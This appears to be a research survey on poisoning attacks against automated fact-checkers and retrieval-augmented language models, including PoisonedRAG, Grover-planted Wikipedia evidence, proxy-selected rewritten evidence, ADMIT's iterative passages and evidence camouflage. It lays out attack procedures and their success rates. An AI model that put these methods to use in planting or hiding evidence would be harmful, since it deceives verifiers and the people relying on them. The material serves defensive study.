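Zou and colleagues also tested PoisonedRAG on 100 FEVER claims, aiming for a wrong verdict instead of a wrong answer. Planted texts made up 98% of the retrieved texts, and the attack succeeded on 97% of claims. The version that used the retriever's parameters got slightly more planted texts retrieved (99%) but succeeded less often (88%). Optimising the wording for the retriever may have made the meaning of some texts less clear. In tests by He and colleagues, PoisonedRAG was less effective against agentic fact-checkers. Other attacks go further by optimising evidence against a proxy verifier.

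### Generated articles added to Wikipedia

The false passage in PoisonedRAG resembles the evidence that Du and colleagues planted two years earlier in the founding experiment on automated fact verification. They generated their evidence with Grover, an existing language model from 2019 trained to write news articles. Grover wrote ten articles for each claim, using the claim as the headline. The researchers split the articles into paragraphs and added 995,829 of these to FEVER's collection of about 5.4 million Wikipedia texts.

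One claim was that Starrcade, an annual wrestling event, "began in 1988". The Wikipedia evidence refutes the start year, since it describes the 1988 event as the sixth. Grover generated a sentence describing Starrcade as a monthly event held between 1988 and 2003, which agrees with the claim about the year but contradicts it about the event being annual.

The attack targeted CorefBERT, KGAT and MLA, three verification models that ranked high on the FEVER leaderboard. It used only claims labelled Refuted or Not Enough Information and aimed to change the verdict to Supported. The table gives the share of claims each model labelled correctly.

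| Evidence | CorefBERT | KGAT | MLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Wikipedia texts | 73.05% | 70.76% | 75.92% |
| With at most one planted sentence retrieved | 34.80% | 34.08% | 60.93% |
| With all planted articles available | 28.59% | 29.02% | 51.86% |
| Planted articles only | 21.18% | 23.43% | 29.05% |

When all the planted articles were available, CorefBERT and KGAT did worse than random guessing among three labels. Most of the changed verdicts became Supported, which was the goal of the attack.

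A single planted sentence caused most of the loss in these two models. KGAT lost 36.68 percentage points with one planted sentence, and only another 5.06 when the researchers removed the one-sentence limit. More evidence did not weaken the effect either. When the researchers doubled the number of sentences the verifier read from five to ten, of which one was planted, the loss on refuted claims barely changed, from 23.87 to 23.69 points, and the loss on claims labelled Not Enough Information rose from 49.49 to 50.81.

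MLA lost less accuracy, and the researchers found that retrieval explained part of the difference by swapping components between MLA and KGAT. MLA's sentence retriever had harder training, which included sentences that look relevant but don't help settle the claim. About 50% of the sentences it selected were planted, compared with 62.5% for KGAT's retriever. Giving KGAT's verifier the MLA retriever raised its accuracy on refuted claims from 42.45% to 49.89%.

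The reverse swap had a much larger effect. With KGAT's retriever, the MLA verifier's accuracy on refuted claims dropped from 71.84% to 23.42%, well below KGAT's own score. The extra planted sentences are unlikely to explain the whole drop. Du and colleagues suggest that each verifier had adapted to its own retriever during training, so a verifier that seems robust in one system may not be robust in another.

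### Random sentences and real news as controls

Planted sentences take places that genuine evidence would otherwise fill. The drop in accuracy might therefore come from the loss of good evidence and have little to do with the false content. To test this, the researchers replaced the planted sentences with random ones from FEVER's Wikipedia collection and measured how much accuracy KGAT lost:

| Sentences that replaced genuine evidence | Loss on Refuted claims | Loss on Not Enough Information claims |
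|---|---|---|
| All retrieved planted sentences | 30.05 points | 53.42 points |
| Random sentences in the same places | 6.63 points | 7.73 points |
| One planted sentence | 23.87 points | 49.49 points |
| One random sentence | 1.86 points | 7.01 points |

Lost evidence accounts for only a small part of the damage. The content of the planted sentences accounts for the rest.

A second control replaced Grover's articles with text that people had already published. The researchers collected 74 million web documents, mostly news since 2018, that shared keywords with the claims. Adding these documents to the evidence collection reduced KGAT's accuracy from 70.76% to 67.10% and CorefBERT's from 73.05% to 70.44%.

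The news documents did worse than Grover's articles on both conditions for success. The sentence retriever chose their sentences much less often, even though 99% of claims matched at least one news document, compared with 87% for Grover's articles. Accuracy also fell less when every retrieved sentence came from the news. For the Starrcade claim, the news sentence was about a wrestler who lost his unbeaten record at the 1998 event, which is irrelevant to when Starrcade began.

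Du and colleagues conclude that synthetic disinformation deceives verifiers more than false content written by people, but their comparison doesn't quite support that. Few people have any reason to spread falsehoods about FEVER's claims, so most of the news in the control was probably true or irrelevant. The control does show that a small amount of text written for a particular claim does much more harm than a large amount of loosely related text. False articles written by a person for each claim might have worked as well as Grover's, but would have taken far longer to write.

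The researchers also tested whether ordinary readers would catch the planted text. For each of 1,000 claims, they showed three crowdworkers five pieces of evidence and asked which ones a machine had written. The workers found only 23.6% of the machine-written sentences, and when they flagged a sentence, they were right 48.6% of the time. They had to judge isolated sentences by style, without checking facts. An editor who looked up the source might do better, but style will be even less help with current language models, which write far more fluently than Grover.

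### Sentences inserted into existing articles

In a second attack, Du and colleagues added sentences to genuine articles, as a malicious Wikipedia editor might. They used a program to paraphrase the false claim and appended the result to articles relevant to the claim. For comparison, they also appended sentences that a careful reader would ignore, in which another program had swapped names, numbers or other key words. For example, one claim gave 2011 as the year of Damon Albarn's debut album, and this second program changed it to a sentence about the debut of a "Stefan Blur" in 1822.

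| Sentence added to existing articles | CorefBERT | KGAT | MLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.05% | 70.76% | 75.92% |
| Claim with key words swapped | 53.83% | 42.82% | 60.93% |
| Paraphrase of the claim | 32.62% | 37.22% | 52.72% |
| The claim itself | 4.78% | 11.90% | 25.17% |

Paraphrases did about as much damage as whole generated articles. Editing several articles changed more verdicts than editing one, but a single edit often caused a large drop.

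The sentences with swapped words lowered KGAT's accuracy on claims labelled Not Enough Information from 69.01% to 16.74%, although they should have had no effect. The paraphrases lowered it less, to 22.70%. On refuted claims, the sentences with swapped words lowered KGAT's accuracy by only 3.6 points, and MLA's accuracy rose from 78.71% to 81.83%. The verifiers may have treated the swapped details as contradicting the claim and labelled it Refuted. If so, the sentences caused many errors but few of the Supported verdicts an attacker would want.

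### Scientific claims, COVID-19 and true claims

The researchers planted 21,963 generated texts among SciFact's genuine abstracts and tested three systems. One score, for finding the right abstracts and labelling them correctly, fell from 51.03 to 25.57 for VeriSci, from 58.04 to 37.46 for SciKGAT and from 55.52 to 41.31 for ParagraphJoint.

Grover was trained on little scientific writing and produced text closer to medical news. One text, about diabetes in India, contained a garbled figure in the trillions. The systems still retrieved such texts as evidence. The score also falls when a planted text displaces a genuine abstract, so it doesn't measure how many verdicts changed in the attacker's favour. The planted texts also outnumbered the genuine ones by four to one, which few attackers could achieve in the real scientific literature.

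COVID-Fact is a set of claims about COVID-19 from a Reddit forum, with evidence from Google searches. In an attack on 271 refuted claims, a baseline system's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 69.4%.

Discrediting true claims proved harder. To attack a true claim, the researchers had to give Grover a false counterclaim to write about. With automatically generated counterclaims, KGAT's accuracy on supported FEVER claims rose slightly after the attack, from 86.2% to 87.5%. The researchers then wrote counterclaims by hand for 100 claims, but accuracy still rose from 92% to 93%. Grover sometimes wrote text that confirmed the original claim. Given the counterclaim that Bessie Smith couldn't sing, it wrote that she was due to perform at a football game. It had probably learned about her from Wikipedia during training.

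The generator, Grover, was at fault here, so we can learn little from the result about whether verifiers resist false evidence against true claims. A better generator could produce refutations that Grover couldn't. He et al. design their attack to work both against true claims and in support of false ones.

### Claims with little existing evidence

In the main FEVER experiment, accuracy fell most on claims labelled Not Enough Information. With all planted articles available, CorefBERT correctly labelled 39.63% of refuted claims but only 17.54% of those without enough evidence. The figures were 42.45% and 15.59% for KGAT, and 71.84% and 31.87% for MLA. Planted sentences were about equally common in the evidence for both kinds of claim.

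The main reason is probably that when the collection has no evidence about a claim, no genuine sentence contradicts the planted one. A refuted claim has at least one genuine sentence against it, and if the retriever still selects that sentence, the verifier can use it to reach the correct verdict.

Du and colleagues link this to data voids, a term coined in 2018 by Golebiewski of Microsoft's search engine Bing. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defines them as search terms for which relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Its example of an unexploited void is Harrold-Oklaunion, a place in Texas with about 500 people. Most of the search results for it came from services that generate a page for every town, so a new page with a little search optimisation could reach the first page of results.

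Breaking news can suddenly expose a data void. Few people had searched for Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Manipulators used Twitter and Reddit to link the town and the gunman to the left-wing movement Antifa. Within hours they had influenced the first page of search results, and *Newsweek* had repeated the association in a headline. Fact-checkers covering breaking news face the same problem. Golebiewski and boyd argue that deleting bad pages achieves little, because new ones will replace them unless someone supplies good content.

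A lack of competing genuine evidence doesn't explain the whole difference in FEVER. Even when the verifiers were given only planted articles, CorefBERT still did better on refuted claims (27.09% against 15.26%), as did KGAT (31.47% against 15.38%). For MLA the gap almost disappeared. Du and colleagues offer two explanations. Grover's text may have been less misleading for refuted claims, or the language models inside the verifiers may have learned enough about the world to give less weight to some false statements. If the second is right, a model's own knowledge gives some protection, though probably little where data voids occur.

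In April 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 questions based on Russian disinformation to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 for their audit *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) repeated the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited the Pravda network, a group of websites linked to the Kremlin. Almost all of these citations came in response to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered.

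The researchers take this as evidence against "grooming", in which propagandists flood the web so that their claims enter a model's training data. They attribute the citations to "information gaps, not manipulation", but gaps and manipulation can occur together. Someone deliberately published the false pages, and the chatbots found them because nothing better was available. With only 13 questions, the result is fairly weak evidence against poisoned training data, and it isn't evidence against the planting of false pages.

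### From the experiment to a working fact-checker

Du and colleagues identify several limits to their study, including that Grover wrote its articles from the exact claim the system would later check, whereas a real attacker may not know the claim's final wording. Abdelnabi and Fritz report that their planted evidence still worked when the claim changed afterwards, which makes this limit less serious.

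For about 20% of claims, Grover more or less copied the claim into its article, and the verifiers made more errors on these claims. The researchers say this doesn't affect their conclusions. That seems right for CorefBERT, since copying could account for at most 20 of the roughly 44 points it lost. MLA lost only 24 points, so in the worst case copying could explain most of its loss.

The most important limit of the FEVER results is that they don't show how often a planted page would get through the first stage of search. The FEVER systems looked up Wikipedia pages by the names mentioned in a claim, and the generated articles were not on Wikipedia. The researchers therefore treated an article as found if its keywords led to the same Wikipedia pages as the claim's. The planted sentences then competed with genuine ones, and the FEVER figures measure only what happened from that point on.

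Later work fills part of this gap. In PoisonedRAG, an ordinary retriever searching millions of texts returned nearly all of the planted ones. In *ADMIT* (2025), planting one passage per claim in a collection of 5.4 million gave a 58% success rate on FEVER against Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than any that Du and colleagues tested. Both studies assume that the attacker can add texts to the collection. This is plausible for Wikipedia, since Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of its documents. Neither study tested whether an attacker could get a page to rank highly in a commercial search engine.

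In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) assumed that an attacker could already get a false article ranked first. They built four collections of articles about invented people, laws and organisations, so that models could not answer from memory, and then placed one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy on 587 questions fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 48.4% to 16.7%. Several other articles still contained the true answer, and there was no limit on searches. GPT-5 made an average of 6.61 searches and page visits per question, hardly more than the 6.45 without the false article. People who answered 50 of the questions with the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

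The task was question answering, and the researchers gave the models no detailed instructions on how to judge sources. A fact-checking system that compares sources before it answers might do better. Even so, there was only one planted article among plenty of genuine evidence, so a strong model can fail even without a data void.

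## Evidence written to pass an entailment check

Du and colleagues planted Grover's articles without testing whether a verifier would accept them, and some of the sentences contradicted the claims they were meant to support. An attacker can avoid this by testing candidate texts on a proxy verifier and planting only the best ones.

The underlying weakness is the one in the *Reign Over Me* example, where changing a year in the evidence earned a false claim a verdict of Supported. The argument has three premises:

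1. An entailment check tests a relation between two texts, not whether either of them is true.
2. A false text can entail a false claim.
3. The attacker can write one of the texts that the verifier reads.

An attacker can therefore satisfy the check even though the claim is false. An entailment check tests something close to what logicians call validity, which requires only that an argument's conclusion follow from its premises. A sound argument must also have true premises.

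In strict logic, a true text cannot entail a false claim, so the attacker would have to include at least one falsehood. Fact verification uses a looser standard, so a true but selective text can sometimes pass too.

The argument applies to the entailment check, but not to every system that contains one. A language model may reject a text that conflicts with what it learned in training, and a system may also consider who published the text. *Attacks by Content* (2025) calls this second task source criticism and notes that automated fact-checking has not traditionally included it.

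*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, also separates factuality (whether a claim is true) from attribution (whether the cited evidence entails it). It cites an audit of AI search engines in which the cited sources fully supported only about half of the generated sentences. Better entailment checks would catch many of the unsupported sentences, but they would still pass a sentence that accurately repeats a false claim from its source.

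### A fabricated statistic and a copied claim

Suppose someone invents the claim that 62% of cyclists in Norway never wear a helmet and publishes a page about a survey that never took place, in which 1,141 of 1,840 cyclists said they never wore one. The page entails the claim, and a verifier that repeats the division will also get 62%. That check only catches a forger whose numbers disagree, such as one whose page said 26%.

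Current citation checks work much the same way. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), language models judge whether a web page supports a statement that cites it. They look for the statement's facts, numbers and dates on the page, and give a 1 if the page supports them or a 0 if it contradicts or lacks them. The invented survey would earn a 1, which is the correct score for a citation check but doesn't show how many cyclists wear helmets.

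To go further, a verifier would have to find out whether the survey took place, which is much harder. A forger can also use a real institution's name. For example, Qazi and colleagues generated a false sentence about Amazon's sick pay that cites a report by the National Employment Law Project. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 5,880 misleading articles from seven recent language models and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search to check them. Some of the fabricated claims cited real institutions and government agencies, and the checking agent could not settle them without an expert or unpublished data. Checking the articles cost between 3 and 169 times as much as writing them.

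A near copy of the claim is an even simpler way to pass, because every statement entails itself. Abdelnabi and Fritz found that Grover's text for the claim "Tilda Swinton is a vegan" was the same five words. Such a sentence gives a reader no new reason to believe the claim, but it still satisfies an entailment check. This helps explain why, in Du and colleagues' tests, adding the claim itself to Wikipedia articles did even more damage than adding a paraphrase.

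A system can filter out copies by discarding evidence worded too much like the claim. That would not remove the helmet survey, which adds a sample size and a count and could add a method and a date, the same kinds of detail that genuine evidence contains.

### Rewriting and generating evidence for FEVER claims

Abdelnabi and Fritz developed two ways to write such evidence automatically. Their proxy verifier was a BERT model trained to check a claim against a single sentence. It was simpler than the main target, KGAT, which processes five sentences together and models how they relate.

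The first method rewrites genuine evidence to agree with a false claim:

1. The attacker retrieves the two genuine sentences most relevant to the claim, which usually contradict it.
2. A program blanks out the 13 words or word fragments that matter most to the proxy's verdict.
3. T5, a language model, fills in the blanks while reading the false claim.
4. The attacker samples 60 versions and keeps the one that the proxy rates most likely to support the claim.

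There was no ready-made set of false claims paired with supporting evidence, so the researchers trained T5 for the third step on true claims. They blanked out words in the evidence for each claim and had T5 restore them. T5 learned to complete a sentence so that it agreed with the claim, and it did the same when the claim was false.

The second method generates new sentences. The researchers trained GPT-2 on true claims followed by their supporting evidence, then gave it false claims or claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes. They sampled 160 sentences per claim and kept the two that the proxy rated highest, leaving out exact copies of the claim.

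Abdelnabi and Fritz illustrate both methods with the false claim that Yoo Jae Suk hosts the Korean programme *Weekly Idol*. The true evidence names a comedian and a rapper as the hosts. The rewritten sentence is "The show is hosted by Yoo Jae Suk and Kim Jong Un". The generated sentence also names Yoo as host and adds a list of production companies.

Both methods end with the same selection step. If *S* is the set of candidate sentences and *c* is the claim, the attacker plants:

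*s*\* = the sentence *s* in *S* with the highest *P*(Supported | *c*, *s*), as estimated by the proxy

Selection helps because the attacker needs only one good candidate. If each candidate independently has a chance *q* of passing, the chance that at least one of *n* passes is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If 5% of candidates pass, a batch of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one that passes. Real candidates for the same claim are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a generator that rarely succeeds can still produce effective evidence if a good filter selects from its output.

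The table shows the effect on KGAT. The attacker added at most two sentences per claim and left the original evidence in place.

| Planted evidence | Accuracy on refuted claims | Accuracy on claims lacking evidence | Planted sentences retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 72.4% | – |
| Rewritten, without selection | 51.2% | – | 95.2% |
| Rewritten, selected by the proxy | 38.4% | – | 94.4% |
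| Generated, without selection | 61.2% | 60.5% | 70.1% |
| Generated, selected by the proxy | 42.0% | 32.2% | 85.7% |

Selection made a bigger difference for generated text than for rewritten text. Generation lowered accuracy on refuted claims by 10 points without selection and by 29.2 points with it. Rewriting starts from a sentence already about the right subject, so even an unselected rewrite is usually relevant. Text generated by GPT-2 often strayed from the claim, and the model handled negation badly. For the claim that Janet Leigh was incapable of writing, it produced a sentence calling her "a teacher and writer".

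When the attacker used rewriting with selection, only 1.8% of the changed verdicts became Not Enough Information. Nearly all the others became Supported, the verdict the attacker wanted.

An attacker without a proxy verifier can instead use a retriever's relevance scores to decide which words to blank out and which rewrite to keep. This version of the rewriting attack reduced accuracy on refuted claims to 43.7%, nearly as low as with the proxy. Once T5 has replaced the contradictory details, the rewrite that the retriever scores as most relevant often agrees with the claim.

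Adding a single rewritten sentence caused most of the drop in accuracy. Accuracy on refuted claims fell to 44%, even though the collection still contained the sentence that refuted the claim. Adding a second sentence lowered accuracy by only about six more points.

These results are for false and unsettled claims. Attempts to make true claims look false had limited success.

### Reworded claims and the cost of sounding plausible

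Abdelnabi and Fritz also tested their planted evidence on claims that they paraphrased after preparing the evidence. For example, "Murda Beatz's real name is Marshall Mathers" became "Marshall Mathers is Murda Beatz's real name". They kept only paraphrases that contained every name in the original claim and did not change KGAT's verdict when there was no attack.

| Planted evidence | Original claims | Paraphrased claims |
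|---|---|---|
| Rewritten, on refuted claims | 40.5% | 39.1% |
| Generated, on refuted claims | 44.1% | 41.3% |
| Generated, on claims lacking evidence | 33.8% | 32.9% |

KGAT's accuracy was slightly lower on the paraphrased claims, so the attack did not depend on the original wording. Evidence that passes an entailment check should have this property, because a sentence that entails a claim also entails any paraphrase of it. However, the paraphrases were fairly mild, and omitting a name from the claim or translating it into another language would test the retriever harder.

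The attack worked better when GPT-2 was trained on only a tenth of the data. It wrote simpler sentences that stated the claim more directly, and verification accuracy across refuted and unsettled claims fell to 25.1%, compared with about 37% when it was trained on all the data. Training on all the data made the sentences more varied and more like Wikipedia, but they supported the claim less directly.

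An exact copy of the claim makes the strongest match but also looks the most suspicious. Abdelnabi and Fritz compared the embeddings of claims and planted sentences to measure how closely each attack copied the claim. GPT-2 trained on a tenth of the data did more damage than Grover's articles and, by this measure, copied less.

Distance from the claim is only a rough sign of plausibility, because a sentence that doesn't copy the claim may still be hard to believe. The rewritten sentence about *Weekly Idol* adds North Korea's leader as a co-host, and GPT-2's sentence for the Tilda Swinton claim praises her "work as a vegan". The researchers did not test whether readers would believe such sentences.

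### Refining passages against the true evidence

The proxy in those attacks processed each candidate on its own, whereas the target also processed genuine sentences that might contradict it. *ADMIT*, first released in 2025 and since revised, adds genuine counter-evidence to the test. In its black-box attack, the attacker knows the claim and can search the web and add passages to the collection, but can't query the target or remove anything.

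The attack begins with a web search, using a fact-checking tool that turns the claim into search queries and labels each result by whether it supports or opposes the claim. The attacker keeps up to five results that oppose the verdict they want, as a guess at what the target system will find. If there are too few, the attacker adds inconclusive results or has a language model write substitutes.

The attacker then shows three of these results to a proxy verifier, which gives a verdict and a justification. A generator takes both, along with the results, and writes a passage of at most 50 words to overturn the verdict. The proxy judges the claim again with the new passage included. If it doesn't return the desired verdict, the generator analyses the failure and tries again, up to 50 times. GPT-4o served as both the proxy and the generator. The attacker cleared the generator's memory of failed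 attempts every three rounds, because a long record of failures led it to make only small edits. Finally, the attacker adds the search queries to the start of the passage to help the retriever find it.

One of the paper's examples uses the claim "The Netherlands capital is not Amsterdam". The proxy rejected flat denials, stories about historical reforms and invented legal arguments. It accepted a passage that called Amsterdam the constitutional capital but The Hague the de facto capital. The generator had the counter-evidence as input, so it could write a passage that was consistent with most of it.

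Unlike the helmet survey, the passage about The Hague doesn't entail its claim, at least on an ordinary reading, because a constitutional capital is still a capital. The proxy was too lenient in accepting it. A better verifier might resist passages like this one, but not the survey. The published success rates don't distinguish between the two kinds of error.

The experiments covered four benchmarks: FEVER, SciFact, Climate-FEVER (claims about climate change) and HealthVer (health claims taken from search-result snippets). From each benchmark, the researchers chose 100 claims that GPT-4o judged correctly from clean evidence, half supported and half refuted. The attacker aimed to reverse the verdict, and a result of Not Enough Information counted as a failed attack.

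Eleven language models served as verifiers. With five planted passages per claim, the attack succeeded on average 86% of the time when the system retrieved five passages and 75% when it retrieved ten. On FEVER, five passages are less than one in a million of the texts in the collection.

The lower figure is more informative because when the system retrieved ten passages, at least half of what it read was genuine. When a system retrieves only five, the planted passages can fill every place and leave the verifier with no genuine evidence. The success rate rose by 15.5 points between the fourth and fifth planted passages, compared with 5.0 and 3.1 points for the two previous steps.

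The next table gives averages over the four benchmarks for three of the verifiers, with ten passages retrieved. The researchers adapted PoisonedRAG to the same claims for comparison.

| Verifier | One ADMIT passage | Five ADMIT passages | Five PoisonedRAG passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.0% | 77.5% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.3% | 67.8% | 57.3% |
| o1-mini | 47.8% | 62.5% | 49.8% |

ADMIT's advantage over PoisonedRAG came from the content of its passages, not from how often they were retrieved. When the system retrieved ten passages, it found all of PoisonedRAG's and at least 99% of ADMIT's.

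Two further experiments support this. When the researchers removed both the counter-evidence and the proxy on FEVER, the success rate against o1-mini fell by about 32 points, and most of the attacks that no longer succeeded produced a verdict of Not Enough Information. Because they removed both together, the result doesn't show which mattered more. When they allowed only one attempt per passage, the success rate against GPT-4o fell on every benchmark, for example from 82% to 65% on SciFact.

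Depending on the benchmark, 26% to 46% of passages passed the proxy's check on the first attempt, and 19% to 44% used all 50 attempts. The attack planted the last version of a passage even if no version had passed. Even with the repeated attempts, five passages for one claim cost only $0.40 to $0.70 in model fees.

### Justifications that follow the planted evidence

In every successful ADMIT attack, the justification stated the verdict the attacker wanted. This is a weak test because the rest of the justification may not argue for that verdict. Some justifications added qualifications. In one FEVER case, o1-mini answered Refuted but wrote a justification that rejected the planted passage and agreed with the genuine evidence.

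A second entailment check could catch that kind of inconsistency. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, a sound explanation should have a published justification that is entailed by the evidence the system actually used. Two specialised systems guarantee this by design, but the survey found no general-purpose tool that checks it.

Such a tool would help catch explanations that a model made up after reaching its verdict. It would not help with a justification that accurately reports a planted passage. If *E* includes the invented helmet survey, a justification that quotes the 62% figure passes. The o1-mini justification might also pass, because it agreed with the genuine evidence. A further check would be needed to compare it with the verdict.

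A justification that contradicts its verdict is a warning sign, but one that is clear, consistent and well cited may only mean that the attacker wrote convincing evidence. Readers therefore have to check where the evidence came from.

### Why passages made against one model work on others

ADMIT wrote its passages against GPT-4o alone and then reused them unchanged on ten other models from several companies, including the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and o1-mini. Against GPT-4o, the success rate was about 84% with five passages retrieved and 68% with ten. The average across all 11 models was higher.

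The passages worked better on models they were not written for, partly because GPT-4o was harder to mislead than most of the open models. A passage that misled GPT-4o was therefore likely to mislead them too. The choice of claims also contributed. GPT-4o had classified all of them correctly beforehand, but the researchers did not check whether the other models had, so some of the successes against those models may be errors they would have made anyway.

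The attacker doesn't need a model as strong as GPT-4o. In a separate test on FEVER, Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model, replaced GPT-4o as both generator and proxy. Qwen's passages succeeded against GPT-4o 62% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4o's own passages. Against Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen's passages succeeded less often than GPT-4o's, at 63% compared with 74%.

If a false passage entails a claim, every competent verifier should classify it as supporting the claim, because developers train verifiers to recognise entailment whatever their design. Such an attack should therefore transfer between verifiers more readily than one that exploits a quirk of a single model.

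In Abdelnabi and Fritz's experiments, rewritten evidence transferred between models better than evidence with letters swapped for look-alike characters, an attack that depends on how a model splits text into pieces. They selected the evidence with a BERT proxy and tested it on three more verifiers. On refuted claims, rewritten evidence lowered accuracy from 72.8% to 36.9% for CorefBERT, from 74.7% to 44.9% for a larger KGAT built on RoBERTa, and from 77.5% to 42.1% for a RoBERTa version of CorefBERT. On supported claims, character swaps cut accuracy to 39.9% for CorefBERT but only to 65.1% for the RoBERTa version.

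Documents written to attack one model can also work on others. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) describes documents that make a question-answering system give vague, unhelpful answers. Documents written against Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, had this effect 67.03% of the time on GPT-4.1 mini and 71.43% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, though Claude 3.5 Haiku was more resistant. The paper attributes this to weaknesses that different model families share, such as how they respond to ambiguity and conflicting sources. The result is only indirect evidence about fact-checkers, because the attack aimed to produce vague answers rather than false verdicts.

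Attacks do not transfer between verifiers for every claim. One ADMIT passage cited an invented leaked report to support the claim that the sea level around Tuvalu is not rising. Llama 3.3 70B accepted it, but GPT-4o and o1-mini mentioned the report and relied on the genuine evidence. On average, though, an operator gains little by keeping the choice of verifier secret, because an attacker can practice on a different one.

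### What the verifier already knows

A verifier's own knowledge might provide the protection that an entailment check lacks. *ADMIT* offers some support for this. Its attack still succeeded on 52% of the FEVER claims that GPT-4o judged correctly both with and without evidence, compared with 98% of those for which it answered Not Enough Information both times.

An attacker can also write evidence to fit a model's background knowledge. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 draft false evidence for false claims based on news articles. A reviewer role then checked the draft for conflicts with widely known facts, and a third role revised it to remove them. The reviewer therefore works like a proxy verifier, but it tests whether a model would accept the evidence, whereas an entailment check tests only what follows from it.

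Several models then rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The table gives GPT-5's average ratings. "Easy" claims contain obvious errors that a model could reject from memory, while "hard" ones distort the original article only slightly.

| Evidence shown to GPT-5 | Easy claims | Medium claims | Hard claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.94 |
| First draft | 1.26 | 1.61 | 1.72 |
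| After one revision | 2.39 | 3.28 | 3.57 |
| After three revisions | 2.86 | 3.65 | 3.91 |

The first drafts of the evidence had almost no effect, and on the harder claims they made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical. A newer model clearly does more than check whether a text agrees with a claim. But one round of revision overcame most of that resistance, and a single piece of revised evidence raised GPT-5's ratings by 85.4%. Human experts judged 89.5% of the revised evidence credible, so attackers are no longer hindered much by awkward sentences like those GPT-2 wrote.

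Qwen-turbo was more vulnerable with its reasoning mode on. After three revisions, it rated the hard claims at 4.05 with reasoning on and 3.36 with it off. Without any evidence, the ratings were almost equal, at 2.03 and 2.09. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models build well on the premises they receive and put "logical validity" ahead of "factual veracity". This fits the argument about entailment, but a comparison within one model is weak support for a general rule.

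Some of the higher ratings are reasonable, because the models read only the claim and the fabricated evidence, with no genuine sources to compare. Someone who knows nothing about a recent event has good reason to find a claim about it more believable after reading a credible report. The easy claims are a better test of whether false evidence can override knowledge. On those claims, GPT-5's average rating more than doubled but stayed just below the middle of the scale.

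## True evidence hidden from the checker

Camouflaging hides or weakens true evidence, so the attacker does not have to make the verifier accept something false, as a planted text must. If an attacker removes the year from the sentence "Reign Over Me is a 2007 American drama film", the sentence is still true, but it no longer refutes the claim that the film dates from 2010 or supports the correct claim that it dates from 2007. For both claims, the right verdict on the remaining text is Not Enough Information.

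When Abdelnabi and Fritz paraphrased the evidence to hide details, 83.8% of the changed verdicts became Not Enough Information, compared with 1.8% for their planted rewrites. This camouflaging works only on claims that evidence in the collection supports or refutes, because the attack works by hiding that evidence.

### What an attacker gains from a missing verdict

If a platform warns users only about claims that its checker refutes, a false claim that gets no verdict circulates without a warning. Abdelnabi and Fritz compare this to a denial-of-service attack and worry that it could give users a false sense of security.

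Attacks on true claims may be even more useful to an attacker. Someone rightly accused of misconduct only needs the checker to fail to confirm the accusation. People have already deleted incriminating information and political scandals from Wikipedia by hand. Deletions can look suspicious, so the researchers describe camouflaging as a "smarter delete".

A checker's failure to reach a verdict is also poor evidence of an attack, because it often has ordinary causes. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, tested an open model with 9 billion parameters on 293 claims, using small collections in which the evidence was easy to find. With a single search per claim, the system answered Not Enough Information on 34 claims that should have received a firm verdict, although the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model declined to decide on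 15 of those 33, and the system's validation rules overturned its verdicts on the other 18. An operator who sees only the final label can't tell whether the evidence was hidden, absent or misread.

### Three ways to hide a sentence

Abdelnabi and Fritz tested three families of camouflage on KGAT with FEVER claims, altering up to five sentences per claim.

The first replaces words with others that change a proxy verifier's verdict. A program chooses the replacements from a fixed set of near-synonyms or from words that BERT predicts would fit the sentence. The resulting text can contain grammatical mistakes or false statements.

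The second uses look-alike letters or invisible control characters, which disrupt the software but leave the evidence readable to anyone who opens the page.

The third paraphrases the sentence. An existing summarisation model writes several versions without seeing the claim, and a retriever scores how relevant each version is to the claim. From the set *S* of paraphrases, the attacker keeps:

*s*\* = the paraphrase *s* in *S* with the lowest relevance to the claim *c*

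The least relevant version has probably dropped the decisive detail. Choosing it reverses the selection step in planting and needs no proxy verifier. In a bolder variant, GPT-2 writes a new sentence on the same topic, and that sentence need not be true.

| Change to the evidence | Accuracy on supported claims | Accuracy on refuted claims | Altered sentences retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 71.2% | – |
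| Near-synonyms from a fixed set | 68.9% | 65.4% | 42.1% |
| Words chosen to fit the sentence | 50.7% | 59.7% | 30.3% |
| Look-alike characters | 39.6% | 50.3% | 55.2% |
| Paraphrase without the decisive detail | 51.0% | 54.3% | 54.4% |
| New sentence on the same topic | 29.9% | 46.8% | 30.9% |

The paraphrases lowered accuracy on true claims from 89.0% to 51.0%, even though every remaining sentence can still be true. The system retrieved more than half of the paraphrased sentences, so the evidence often reached the verifier without the detail needed to judge the claim. Not Enough Information is then the correct label for the text the verifier received. The researchers suggest that software that reads text from an image could recover the original words after character changes, but it can't restore a detail that the page no longer contains.

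The same attack lowered accuracy on refuted claims by 16.9 points, compared with 38 for supported claims. KGAT may not have needed the evidence to judge some of the refuted claims, since Schuster and colleagues showed that a model trained on FEVER can often guess Refuted from a negation in the claim.

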